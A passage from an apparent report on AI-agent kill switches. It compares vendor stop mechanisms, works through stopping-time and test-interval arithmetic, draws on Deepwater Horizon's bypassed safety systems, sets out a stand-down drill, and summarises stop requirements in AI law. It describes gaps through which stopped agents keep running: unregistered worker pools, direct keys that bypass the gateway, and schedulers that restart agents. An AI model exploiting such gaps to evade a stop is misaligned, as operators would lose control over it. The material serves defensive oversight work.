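| One action restores the agent's exact earlier state | One action restores its access to models |

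MuleSoft's quarantine acts at the model proxy, the gateway between agents and language models, so it cuts the agent off from its model but leaves the harness running. MuleSoft also claims that other agents will refuse the quarantined agent's requests.

Ordinary changes could undo this protection. An administrator applies the policy to each proxy separately, so a new proxy without it gives a quarantined agent another route to a model. The kill switch identifies agents by exactly matching a value in their tokens. If someone changes which value the detection policy reads but not which one the kill switch reads, the system may flag an agent under one name and try to block it under another. By default, the detection policy also waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and problem, so missing an alert can delay the response by that long.

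MuleSoft's control plane has to send the stop to the customer's gateways, because the feature works only on gateways that customers run themselves. According to Cequence's *Mulesoft Flex Gateway Passive Integration Connected Mode*, the gateway keeps a connection open and receives new policies over it in real time. MuleSoft's *Configuring Omni Gateway Configuration Caching in Connected Mode* states that a gateway that loses this connection uses its stored settings until it reconnects. The kill switch is a policy, so a stop ordered during a disconnection would probably not take effect until the gateway reconnects, but MuleSoft does not address this case.

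MuleSoft's *Omni Gateway Release Notes* (2026) list several faults on this route. In July the company fixed a bug that kept gateways from receiving updates after a hostname change. In August it fixed unexpected disconnections under heavy traffic and a delay in passing on updates. The notes do not connect these faults with the kill switch, and some may predate it. MuleSoft's separate notes on its management console report a fix to a Security tab that had shown data from only the default environment. Operators review and quarantine flagged agents on the Security page, so they may not have seen agents flagged in other environments.

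The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports that CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. The product is meant to end the agent on the machine where it runs, which would stop the harness as well as its use of the model. But CrowdStrike says the stop works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the machine itself, so the endpoint stop was apparently not ready at launch. The product also cuts off the agent's network access and prevents it from restarting, but only on the machines the administrator selects. CrowdStrike's announcement, like MuleSoft's, cites no tests.

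Both products rely on someone choosing the right agent to stop. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says that choosing the right agent is harder than stopping it. MuleSoft cites a survey of 306 security chiefs in which fewer than half could identify every agent in their organisation.

### How long a stop can take

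An operator can estimate the worst case by adding up the delays:

stopping time = notice + decide + reach the control + propagate + the longer of remaining token life and queue drain

Propagation is the time the command takes to reach every part of the system. Queue drain is the time queued jobs take to finish. The formula uses the longer of the last two delays because they run at the same time. In the worst case, the agent renews its token just before the identity system stops issuing new ones.

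Suppose staff need five minutes to notice a problem, ten to decide, three to reach the control and one for the command to spread. The queue takes eight minutes to drain, and the agent performs four actions a minute.

| Design | Calculation in minutes | Stopping time | Actions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token | 5 + 10 + 3 + 1 + 15 | 34 minutes | 136 |
| 12-hour token | 5 + 10 + 3 + 1 + 720 | 739 minutes | 2,956 |
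| Gateway that checks every call, including queued ones, where the last call takes two minutes | 5 + 10 + 3 + 1 + 2 | 21 minutes | 84 |

Draining the queue faster would not help with either token, because each token outlasts the queue. The gateway makes token lifetime and queue draining irrelevant, and its real total would be somewhat below 84 because it blocks new calls while the last one finishes. People account for 18 of the remaining 21 minutes, so the operator would now gain more from better monitoring and a quicker decision than from a faster signal.

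The formula holds only if the stop reaches everything. If a forgotten worker process bypasses the gateway, or another program restarts the agent, the agent could keep acting indefinitely.

### Dealing with half-finished work

The cleanest moment to stop an agent is just before its next side effect, meaning a change outside the agent such as a payment or an email. *Atomix* (2026), a research prototype, creates more such moments by making a tool's effects permanent in a separate step after the tool runs. In its travel-booking example, the agent can get a refund on a flight hold and cancel a hotel for a fee, but it cannot recall a confirmation email. If the email is held until the rest of the booking has succeeded, a stop before then leaves no email to recall. *Cordon* (2026) also holds back external effects, and blocks them if the task as a whole fails its checks. Holding back an effect doesn't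 work when the agent needs the real result, such as a booking number, to continue.

Operators must also cancel queued actions, or make the queue's workers check the flag before each job. An action that has already started is harder to handle. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that retrying is safe only if there is evidence that the action did not happen, if repeating it has no further effect, or if the receiving system removes duplicates. Undoing an action can fail too, and the paper cites a security analysis in which returning an agent to a saved checkpoint led to a double payment.

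Some kill switches undo unfinished work automatically. Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for its agent toolkit, describes one that rolls back every unfinished step. The preview version cannot pass work to a substitute agent. In the tutorial's example, the program that calls the switch supplies the list of unfinished steps, so a step missing from that list would presumably not be rolled back.

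A person who takes over needs to know what has finished, what may have finished and what never started. *HearthNet* (2026), an experimental system for smart homes, keeps a record of this outside the agent. After a failure, it closes confirmed tasks. It reissues tasks in progress only if another agent can do them under a new lease; otherwise, it queues them for a retry or refers them to the operator.

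After stopping an agent, the operator has to keep it from starting again. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a scheduler that reboots agent sessions that have been inactive for too long. Such a scheduler could restart a deliberately stopped agent as if it had crashed. OpenClaw, the program that cleared Summer Yue's inbox, has a "heartbeat" feature that by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work on its own, according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026). A lease does the opposite, stopping the agent unless it is renewed.

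A stop needs a lasting record that programs check before they start an agent. In Cohorte AI's *Kill Switches*, a killed agent stays killed after a restart until someone explicitly revives it. The developer has to set up the file that stores this state and load it at startup, so a new startup script that skips the loading step could bring the agent back.

Lu recommends checking the configuration and any saved state before a restart. MuleSoft promises to restore an agent's exact earlier state, which could conflict with this advice. If a malicious instruction in the agent's context caused the problem, restoring that state would also restore the instruction.

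### Full stop or narrower permissions

The identity security research group NHI Mgmt Group argues that fully stopping an agent in a regulated process, such as handling payments or patient records, can cause a second incident because it interrupts the process and leaves staff to recover the work by hand. Drawing on a post by the authorisation company Cerbos, the group recommends a "dimmer switch" that reduces the agent's permissions in stages, for example to read-only and then to none. Some products can already enforce such limits. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes database session limits that an agent cannot loosen from within the session.

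The security company Check Point prefers to steer agents. Its system compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers a safe alternative. ETN, a Finnish electronics magazine, reports that Check Point would stop a hijacked agent immediately but steer one that is pursuing its task too eagerly, a case the company considers much more common. In the company's own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without protection. These laboratory experiments did not test a product, and they covered attacks, whereas Check Point recommends steering mainly for agents that have not been attacked.

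A full stop is most justified when the operator does not yet know what is wrong. Narrowing permissions requires knowing which ones are causing harm, and a read-only agent can still leak data. Steering the agent requires an accurate record of the original task and a reliable judgement about each action. A full stop is also easier to verify than a partial restriction, because any activity after the stop is a fault and nobody has to separate permitted activity from the rest.

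Companies on both sides sell the remedy they recommend, but their positions are compatible. An operator can narrow the agent's permissions when the harmful action is known and something outside the agent can block it, and stop the agent completely when the cause is unclear or the restriction fails. Interrupting a vital process is dangerous, but an outage at the model provider would interrupt it too, so the company needs a fallback even if the operator never uses the stop button.

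### Automatic stop or human decision

MuleSoft argues that a person should decide whether to stop an agent, because someone who can see the agent's identity, owner and permissions can act precisely. CrowdStrike's switch also needs an administrator to trigger it. But Check Point argues that a person cannot react fast enough to a hijacked agent, and Microsoft's tutorial likewise calls for controls that work before anyone has looked at a dashboard.

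Some vendors offer automatic stops. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent whose security score falls below a threshold. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design can, within milliseconds, quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary. In the long term, OpenAI plans to shut down severe cases without human involvement.

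Whether to automate the stop depends partly on the cost of false stops. In the gateway example, automation would remove the ten minutes spent deciding and the three spent reaching the control, which would prevent 52 wrong actions. If each wrong action costs $50, that saves $2,600. If a false stop costs $200, automation saves money as long as there are fewer than 13 false stops for every real one.

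A fairly accurate detector could still exceed that limit. If one run in 10,000 is harmful and the detector wrongly stops one in 500 harmless runs, it will make about 20 false stops for every harmful run, and having a person decide would be cheaper. If each wrong action cost $500, the limit would rise to 130 false stops per harmful run, and automatic stopping would be the better choice.

MuleSoft says a mistaken stop wastes only seconds because the operator can reverse it with one action. This leaves out the time before someone notices the mistake and the work of sorting out unfinished tasks.

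An operator can make automatic stops less disruptive by automating only a temporary pause and leaving a person to decide whether to resume, roll back the work or revoke access. If nobody is available to decide, the agent may be left waiting, as Waymo's cars were.

The kill switch described in ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) looks for faulty triggers that repeatedly start an agent on the same records. It checks once a day and by default only sends warnings. If the customer turns on enforcement, it disables the trigger on the third consecutive day. That may be fast enough for its purpose, which is to limit the customer's bill, but it would not stop an agent from deleting a database.

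False stops can also weaken the rest of the stop path. One of Cohorte AI's example settings kills every agent if any one exceeds 50,000 events. That many events may indicate a fault in a small deployment but be normal a year later. Staff who keep losing work may raise the limit, exempt the busiest agents or give those agents direct keys to the services they use. Check Point warns that users will work around controls that interrupt too readily. These workarounds can remain long after someone has corrected the limit. An agent with a direct key bypasses the gateway whether a program or a person orders the stop.

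## Testing and monitoring the stop path

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had also worked around safety controls that interrupted them too readily. Gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the rig on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, and the well leaked for 87 days. Several functions meant only for such an emergency failed or went unused. Some of the faults existed before the accident, and the right tests could have revealed them.

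### What failed on the Deepwater Horizon

Mike Williams, a technician on the rig, testified that he had found a fire alarm system "inhibited" about a year earlier. A control panel would still show a problem, but no general alarm would sound. He said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010). He last complained about this three days before the explosion.

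The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) concluded that several gas detectors on the Deepwater Horizon were bypassed or out of order on the night of the explosion, and that the crew had bypassed an automatic shutdown system. Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed the findings. It released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and part of an April inspection that found no inhibited detectors except those being serviced, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. Transocean also objected that the Coast Guard had certified the rig as compliant seven months before the accident, ProgramBusiness reports. Neither inspection proves that the safety systems were working that night, because a crew can change an alarm's settings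 after the inspector leaves.

*Critical Alarms*, from the shipping news site gCaptain, argues that inhibiting an alarm only turned off the automatic actions that would have followed, and that officers on the bridge still received the alarm. The Coast Guard's account partly supports this, since the bridge did receive several gas alarms. However, nobody had set the detectors to shut down the engines automatically. The bridge crew had no training or procedure on when to shut them down by hand, and nobody did. An immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion near the engine rooms.

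After the explosions, a supervisor tried to disconnect the rig from the well. The control panel appeared to show normal operation, but he worked out that the signal had never left the panel. The refund agent's console similarly displayed "stopped" while a pool of workers kept running.

That left the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the sea floor. One ram was designed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Either of two control pods, blue and yellow, could operate it. If the pods lost power, communication and hydraulic pressure from the rig, a "deadman" function should have closed the ram on battery power. Like a lease on an AI agent, the deadman function responded to a loss of contact.

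Investigators disagree about whether the deadman function worked. BP found in its *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) that the blue pod's batteries had too little charge and that an important valve in the yellow pod was faulty. It concluded that the function had probably failed. It also concluded that the ram did not close until an underwater vehicle triggered it 33 hours after the explosions, and that it then failed to seal the well. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the ram had closed on the first night but had punctured the pipe instead of sealing it, because the pipe had buckled.

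The board also found incorrect wiring in both pods. In the blue pod, it had drained the battery. In the yellow pod, it made two electric coils oppose each other, but a weak battery disabled one coil, which let the other open the valve. If this is right, the yellow pod worked only because the weak battery offset the wiring fault, and replacing the battery without correcting the wiring would have stopped the pod from working.

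The pods normally drew power from the rig, so everyday use would not have shown that the emergency batteries were flat. Only a test that cut off the rig's supply could have shown that. Even that test would not have revealed the buckled pipe, because the blowout caused the buckling. A stop mechanism that passes a test in calm conditions can therefore still fail in an emergency.

### Proof tests and bypass logs

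Refineries and chemical plants use proof tests to find dormant faults, and the international standard IEC 61511 requires these tests for their safety functions. One such function might be a pressure sensor, a controller, and a valve that shuts when the pressure is too high. In a proof test, staff follow a written procedure to simulate high pressure and check that the valve closes. They test the whole chain at set intervals and record the result.

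Closing the valve can halt production, so some plants move it only part of the way between full tests. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it shuts tightly. Many tests of an agent's stop path are also partial. For example, pressing stop on an idle worker shows that the command arrives, but not what happens to a payment in progress.

Staff sometimes need to switch off a safety function for repairs or testing. IEC 61511 allows these bypasses but requires time limits, other protection in the meantime, and a log. Under a rule like this, someone on the Deepwater Horizon would have had to justify the inhibited alarm repeatedly over the year instead of once.

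An operator of AI agents could keep the same kind of log for every exception that weakens the stop path. The entries below are invented examples for the refund agent.

| Exception | Reason | Protection in the meantime | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access tokens last 12 hours | Long jobs fail halfway | The gateway checks for revocation at every call | 14 days |
| Alert level for refunds per hour doubled | A sale brings in more returns | A clerk reviews a sample of refunds every hour | 10 days |
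| New worker pool does not read the stop flag | The code isn't ready | The pool runs only while an engineer who can switch off its machines is on duty | 7 days |

When an entry expires, the system should restore the stricter setting automatically, after warning the owner. Otherwise the log only records how the stop path was weakened. People can also renew exceptions out of habit, just as they approve prompts, so a third renewal might need approval from someone more senior. Claude Code's allow rules would benefit from expiry dates too.

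### How often to test

The right interval depends on how quickly a team changes its systems. Suppose it makes 20 changes a week, and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking the stop path. After *n* changes, the chance that the path is broken is:

chance broken = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to 2.0% after one week (20 changes) and 22.9% after 13 weeks (260 changes). An emergency can occur at any point between two tests, so the average over the interval is more useful. It is about 1% with weekly tests and 12% with quarterly ones. IEC 61511 grades safety functions by the same kind of average, and its lowest grade requires less than 10%, so a stop path tested quarterly would not qualify.

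These figures assume that tests find every fault and that the team repairs each one immediately. If weekly tests can detect only 80% of faults, the rest accumulate. Each change then has a 0.02% chance of causing a fault that the tests cannot detect, and after a year (1,040 changes) the chance of at least one such fault is 18.8%. The table shows the effect on the average.

| Testing over a year | Average chance that the stop path is broken |
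|---|---|
| A complete test every 13 weeks | 12% |
| A weekly test that finds 80% of faults | 10% |
| The same weekly test, plus a complete one every 13 weeks | 3% |
| A complete test every week | 1% |

Combining weekly partial tests with a complete test every quarter works well, while weekly partial tests alone are hardly better than quarterly complete tests alone. The combination is also convenient, because partial tests are easy to automate and complete ones take up people's time.

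A second way to stop the agent also helps, though less than it might seem. Suppose the operator can use either the stop flag or the gateway, and each is broken 12% of the time. If their faults were fully independent, both would be broken 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12). But both may depend on the same login or the same on-call engineer. If they share 10% of their faults, the figure is:

(0.12 × 0.10) + (0.12 × 0.90)² ≈ 2.4%

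Shared faults cause about half of this. Testing both weekly would reduce the total to about 0.1%, nearly all of it from shared faults, so the operator would then gain most by separating the logins.

Testing two independent controls on the same day raises the chance that both are broken at once from 1.4% to 1.9%, because both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Alternating the tests, with one every six and a half weeks, lowers the chance to 1.2%.

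The 0.1% is an assumption, but a team can estimate its own rate from its test results. If the path was broken in two of eight quarterly tests, the rate would be about 0.11% per change. Eight tests are too few for a precise estimate, and some changes are far riskier than others. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that a team that makes changes twice as often needs to test about twice as often.

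### A stand-down drill, step by step

The nearest equivalent of a complete proof test for AI agents is a stand-down drill, in which people order agents to stop and then check that their activity and access have ended. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a November 2026 proposal aimed especially at national security and critical infrastructure, would deny agents access to systems until they pass one. It also calls for testing agents as a team, which is sensible because a test of one agent cannot reveal a subagent that never receives the order. A drill before deployment is not enough, however, because a stop path that works on the first day can stop working later.

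For the refund agent, a drill could have seven steps:

1. **Prepare.** The team lists every process, subagent, credential and queue that should stop, sets a time limit for each, and names someone who can call off the drill. Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends working out in advance what the team can isolate without breaking production.
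2. **Start realistic work.** The agent receives simulated complaints and starts subagents. Some refunds wait in the retry queue, and an email to a customer is scheduled for an hour later.
3. **Create a problem for the monitor to find.** A faulty price file is better than a phone call to the engineer, because it also tests the alert.
4. **Order the stop halfway through the work.** The on-call engineer uses the normal console and login, without special help.
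5. **Time every stage.** The team records when the alert fired, when the engineer received it, when she decided, when she pressed stop, and when each part of the system last acted.
6. **Check the results independently.** Someone looks for running processes on the machines, tries the old credentials, inspects the queues, and searches the payment provider's test records for new refunds.
7. **Test the restart.** The agent should stay off when its machine reboots and start again only when an authorised person restarts it. It should not repeat refunds that it has already made.

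Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a similar drill for network operators, in which a message to a supplier is pending and an account update is queued. He points out that a green light on a dashboard is not enough evidence that the stop worked. The agent's own report is not enough either. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends using logs that the receiving system creates and the agent cannot reach.

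An invented set of results shows why the check has to continue for some time after the stop.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The monitor detects faulty refunds |
| 10:02 | The engineer receives the page |
| 10:09 | She decides to stop the agent |
| 10:12 | She gets into the console and presses stop |
| 10:13 | The main agent acts for the last time, and the console displays "stopped" |
| 10:21 | A subagent acts for the last time |
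| 10:27 | The last access token expires |
| 11:00 | The scheduled email goes out |

The stop failed because a separate mail service was holding the email and nobody had cancelled it. A team that finished checking at 10:30 would still have recorded a successful stop in 27 minutes. The team needs to keep watching until the longest-lived token has expired and the last scheduled job has passed its start time.

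The time limits for stopping an agent should be based on the harm it can do. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics agent that keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely. Similarly, if an agent's payment provider allows cancellations for 20 minutes, a stop that takes 27 minutes is too slow.

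Before the restart, the team should also confirm that the stop still works. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that voluntary practices published by US agencies in October 2026 recommend checking monitors, logging and shutdown mechanisms before agents resume. The refund team could test the stop by pressing it again a minute after the restart. The team also has to remove the faulty price file and the simulated complaints, so that they don't cause real losses as Knight Capital's leftover test data did.

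### What to test in production and what to test in a copy

A drill in a copy of the system is safer than one in production, but the copy may differ from the real system. It might have one worker pool where production has two, or use a login service that never fails. A team that tested only in production would avoid the most destructive tests, which are often the most informative.

The team should test in production any part of the stop path that depends on real people, accounts and connections, as long as the test does little harm. Such tests include paging the on-call phone, logging in through the emergency route, and revoking a dummy agent's credentials. The team can also stop a small share of the real agents at a quiet hour and let them finish their work later. If it is afraid to do this with 1% of its agents, it would probably struggle to cope with stopping all of them.

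On the copy, the team can stop the whole fleet at once, cut off the login service or the flag's data store, and interrupt payments at awkward moments. The team can also test a stop with full queues and hundreds of agents running, since some faults appear only under load, as happened during Google's restart in June 2025.

Before each drill, someone should compare the copy with production, especially the list of worker pools, software versions, access token lifetimes, and routes to outside services. Where the two differ, the drill leaves part of the production stop path untested.

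### Checks that run all the time

Between drills, a program can run many partial tests automatically. One test sends a synthetic stop signal to a dummy agent that does harmless work in each worker pool. The control plane sends the signal every hour, and if the dummy is still working a minute later, someone receives an alert. The dummy must run on the same code as the real agents and receive the signal by the same route. If a developer gives the dummy its own stop routine, perhaps to make the test more reliable, the test no longer checks the routine that the real agents use.

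Teams can also test the stop path whenever someone changes it. That should include adding or changing anything that can act with the agent's credentials, such as the refund agent's new worker pool and retry program, and changing the alerts or logins. The test could be short. For the new worker pool, it would start a job there, press stop, and check that the job ends.

Configuration drift is easier to detect when all settings come from one place. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* recommends keeping agents' settings in a central, versioned source and, for more advanced teams, raising an alert when a fleet runs mixed versions. Such an alert might have drawn attention to the refund agent's two kinds of worker. Mixed versions are normal during a staged rollout, so the alert should fire only when they persist beyond a set time. Until every worker has the same version, the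 team should test the stop on each one, because a stop can work on one version and fail on another, as Cloudflare's kill switch did on the older version of its proxy.

Operators also need to constantly compare their inventory of agents with what is running. The most reliable evidence comes from sources outside the inventory, such as credentials in use, calls to the model, the payment provider's log, and the cloud bill. These can reveal agents that are missing from the inventory. If the inventory includes an agent that no longer exists, responders may waste time looking for it.

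An alert test should require a person to respond. The archived channel in the refund example would have accepted a test message without an error, so only a missing reply would have exposed the fault. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, suggests that teams ask whether anyone would receive a page within an hour on a Saturday, and when they last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper". The best way to answer the first question is to send a page on a Saturday, though frequent tests would teach people to ignore the pages.

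### Measuring the time to stop

Time-to-stop is worth tracking across drills. A rise from 12 minutes to 20 over three drills means something in the path is decaying, even though every drill succeeded. The team should record the slowest agent's time as well as the average, because the average can make it hard to notice one agent that takes two hours when 99 others stop in ten seconds. If an agent never stops, the team should report the drill as a failure rather than just leave it out of the average.

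In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a central stop system that, according to its *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every research job has an ID, and the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with the system before producing output. When someone stops a job, the engine rejects any further requests from it. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the engine caches recent permissions and reuses them instead of checking every time.

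Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because code for individual research jobs changes often and is spread across many teams. By the earlier arithmetic, this placement lowers the chance that the stop path is broken after 13 weeks from 22.9% to 1.3% if only one of a team's 20 weekly changes can affect the path.

OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. These checks address the problem of the forgotten checkpoint in July 2026. Control Room is fail-closed, so models produce no output if it goes down. When OpenAI announced the system, this applied only to research on its most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days.

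The 35 seconds cover only part of the stop path, from when the system receives the order to when the job can get no more output from the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program may keep running, so a command the model has already issued could still finish. OpenAI has not published independent test results, or said how often it has used the system or how many of those stops were false alarms.

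A faster switch would have saved little time in the September incident because staff were unsure whether to stop the run at all. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the alert and the response can together take an hour, so a harmful run could last an hour and 35 seconds even if everything worked as planned. The time from the first harmful action to the last would be a better main measure.

### When people have to do the agent's work

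Stopping an agent often means people have to take over its work, and they may be out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. The more reliable an automatic system is, the less practice people get at doing its job, yet they are expected to do it when the system fails.

tianpan.co's *The Warm Standby Problem*, a personal blog post, applies the idea to AI agents and cites two fatal accidents. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic. The crew had about four minutes to recover from a stall, and the flying pilot's reactions made it worse. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was supposed to be watching the road. She had spent almost a third of the previous 21 minutes looking away. The Air France case is the better example of lost skill, whereas the Uber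 driver mainly lost attention, which driving practice would not have restored.

If clerks fell out of practice, the retailer would need more of them to replace the refund agent. The agent's second pool of workers alone issues 240 refunds an hour. Replacing that pool would take 20 clerks if each could handle 12 refunds an hour, but 40 if a year without practice had cut their rate to six. The retailer may not have even 20 clerks available, and a manager who knows this may delay pressing stop. Preparing for manual work therefore makes it easier both to decide to stop the agent and to cope afterwards.

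The blog suggests practice at least every six months for any task where poor human performance would be unacceptable. It compares this with airline pilots, who train in a simulator every six months, and nuclear reactor operators, who spend a week in a simulator for every five or six weeks of work. Six months is a reasonable starting point, but there is no evidence yet that it suits work with AI agents. A retailer could find its own interval by switching the agent off for an hour each quarter and measuring how many refunds people process and how many mistakes they make. If their performance falls between sessions, they need to practise more often.

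Staff also need to know what the agent was doing. The blog recommends that an agent prepare a short briefing before it hands over, listing its actions so far, any it cannot undo, and the decisions still pending. This works for a planned handover, but an agent can't write a briefing after an emergency stop, and nobody should rely on one from an agent that has malfunctioned. The drill should therefore have staff use records kept outside the agent to work out what it left unfinished.

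The problem may get worse as staff change. The first people to supervise an agent usually did its job themselves and can recognise a strange result. Their successors may only ever have watched the agent, so practice would teach them a new skill. A company could have new supervisors do the job by hand for a few weeks before they take charge of the agent.

### Published guidance and evidence on drills

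AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, some of the most specific guidance on rehearsals for AI agents, describes five levels of maturity. At the third level, teams talk through emergency procedures in a tabletop exercise, and at the fourth they carry them out from start to finish in a copy of the system. The guidance warns that contact lists go out of date, that teams often store emergency instructions in the system those instructions are supposed to replace, and that teams test recovery measures one at a time and discover how they fail together only in a real incident.

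AWS recommends tabletop exercises every quarter and full drills twice a year. At the assumed rate of 20 changes a week, a stop path tested only every six months is broken 22% of the time on average, and has a 41% chance of being broken just before each drill. The tabletop exercises would catch some of these faults, such as an old phone number, but not a worker that ignores the stop flag. Testing twice a year may be enough for a team that rarely changes anything or has good automatic tests, but it is too infrequent to rely on alone for most agents. The self-assessment in European trading rules is even less frequent, at once a year.

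The AWS guidance is also mainly about keeping a business going when its agents fail. One suggested trigger for switching to manual work is an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. The refund agent would not have met this threshold, because its doubled refunds went through without errors. A team that follows the guidance should add a drill in which the agent appears to work normally but does the wrong thing.

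No published survey seems to show how many organisations run stand-down drills, and the figures in circulation mostly measure something else. *The 35% Problem* (Wondrasek, 2026) cites a survey by Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, that found 35% of organisations could not shut down a rogue agent. Wondrasek acknowledges that the survey's method is unverified but argues that a Kiteworks survey corroborates it. Kiteworks, which sells data security software, found that 60% of 225 security leaders lacked basic controls to stop a misbehaving agent quickly. The two surveys used different questions and produced quite different results, so they corroborate each other only in suggesting that the problem is common.

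Even with a representative sample, these questions would measure only what managers believe about their controls. The refund agent's owners, for example, would have said in November that they could shut it down. The true share of organisations that cannot stop an agent could therefore be higher than 35%. It could also be lower, because security vendors may attract respondents already worried about their controls.

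In the Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, several security chiefs describe testing a kill switch and finding that some AI services could not stop immediately. They needed a series of isolation steps before they could be confident that a service had ended. This evidence is anecdotal, drawn from a handful of conversations, and the article doesn't report how many other tests went well. The article also cites research by Rubrik, in which 88% of security leaders wanted a way to undo an agent's actions. Rubrik sells software for that purpose, and the figure is weak evidence of whether anyone has tested the tools they already have.

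A useful survey would cover the date of the last drill, what the agents were doing at the time, how long the last agent took to stop, and what the team had to repair afterwards. Researchers would accept "never" as an answer and check a sample of the replies against drill records. Insurers or large customers may be better placed than researchers to collect this information, because they can require the records by contract.

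## What AI law and official guidance require

Legislators could require stand-down drills, much as EU trading rules require yearly tests of kill functions. AI law rarely requires such tests. Most of it contains nothing about stopping a system, and the rest mainly requires a way to stop the system or gives someone the power to order a stop.

### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. The forty include 13 US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would make the result seven out of 28.

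| Instrument | Who stops the system or can order a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company using the system suspends it, and a human overseer can press stop | The company has reason to think the system presents a risk |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
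| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers suspend or recall the system, and authorities can require this | A serious incident |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | The provider stops producing illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service | The provider finds such content, or refuses to correct it |
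| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | The provider limits or stops the service, and regulators can order this | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct faults |
| California AI Transparency Act | The provider revokes a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content |

Only the EU Act, the first Korean act and the Vietnamese law deal with a system in operation. The others provide for ending a service or someone's right to use it, which can leave the system running elsewhere.

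The EU Act is also the only one of the seven that requires companies to build in the ability to halt. The other six are written as if a working control already exists. In Korea, for example, the minister may recommend that companies adopt an emergency shutdown function, but cannot require it. An agency could therefore order a company to use a function that the company never had to build or test. The company may refuse for "good cause", which might well include not having the function.

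### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The refund agent and most coding agents would probably fall outside this category, so the Act would not require their operators to provide a stop button.

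None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, must build the stop button. Before the sale, the provider must also assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and explain them in the instructions for use. Perez points out that these provisions apply before deployment, when the shutdown mechanism has had no time to degrade.

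After deployment, Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the company using the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. The deployer makes this judgment itself, often with little information of its own about the risks. Nobody has to confirm after suspension that the system has stopped running, so the Act's requirements would not reveal a false "stopped" display like the refund agent's.

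Public authorities can take a risky system off the market, and the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But no authority can press a system's stop button or order anyone else to press it.

Article 72 is one of two other parts of the Act that come closer to requiring that the stop button keeps working. It requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale and evaluate whether they still comply with the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A system whose stop button no longer reaches every part of it would not comply. However, the article doesn't prescribe a test, and a provider that studies only performance data could miss the fault, because that data doesn't show what would happen if someone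 pressed the button.

The instructions for use must also describe any necessary maintenance and how often to do it. A provider could list a monthly test of the stop as maintenance, and deployers would have to carry it out because the Act obliges them to follow the instructions. This may be the simplest way to turn the Act's duty to build a stop into a duty to keep it working, but it depends on the provider including the test.

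### Whether a new tool or subagent requires a fresh assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider can do this itself. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

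The table applies this definition to an invented agent that ranks job applicants for an employer.

| Change | Is a new assessment likely? |
|---|---|
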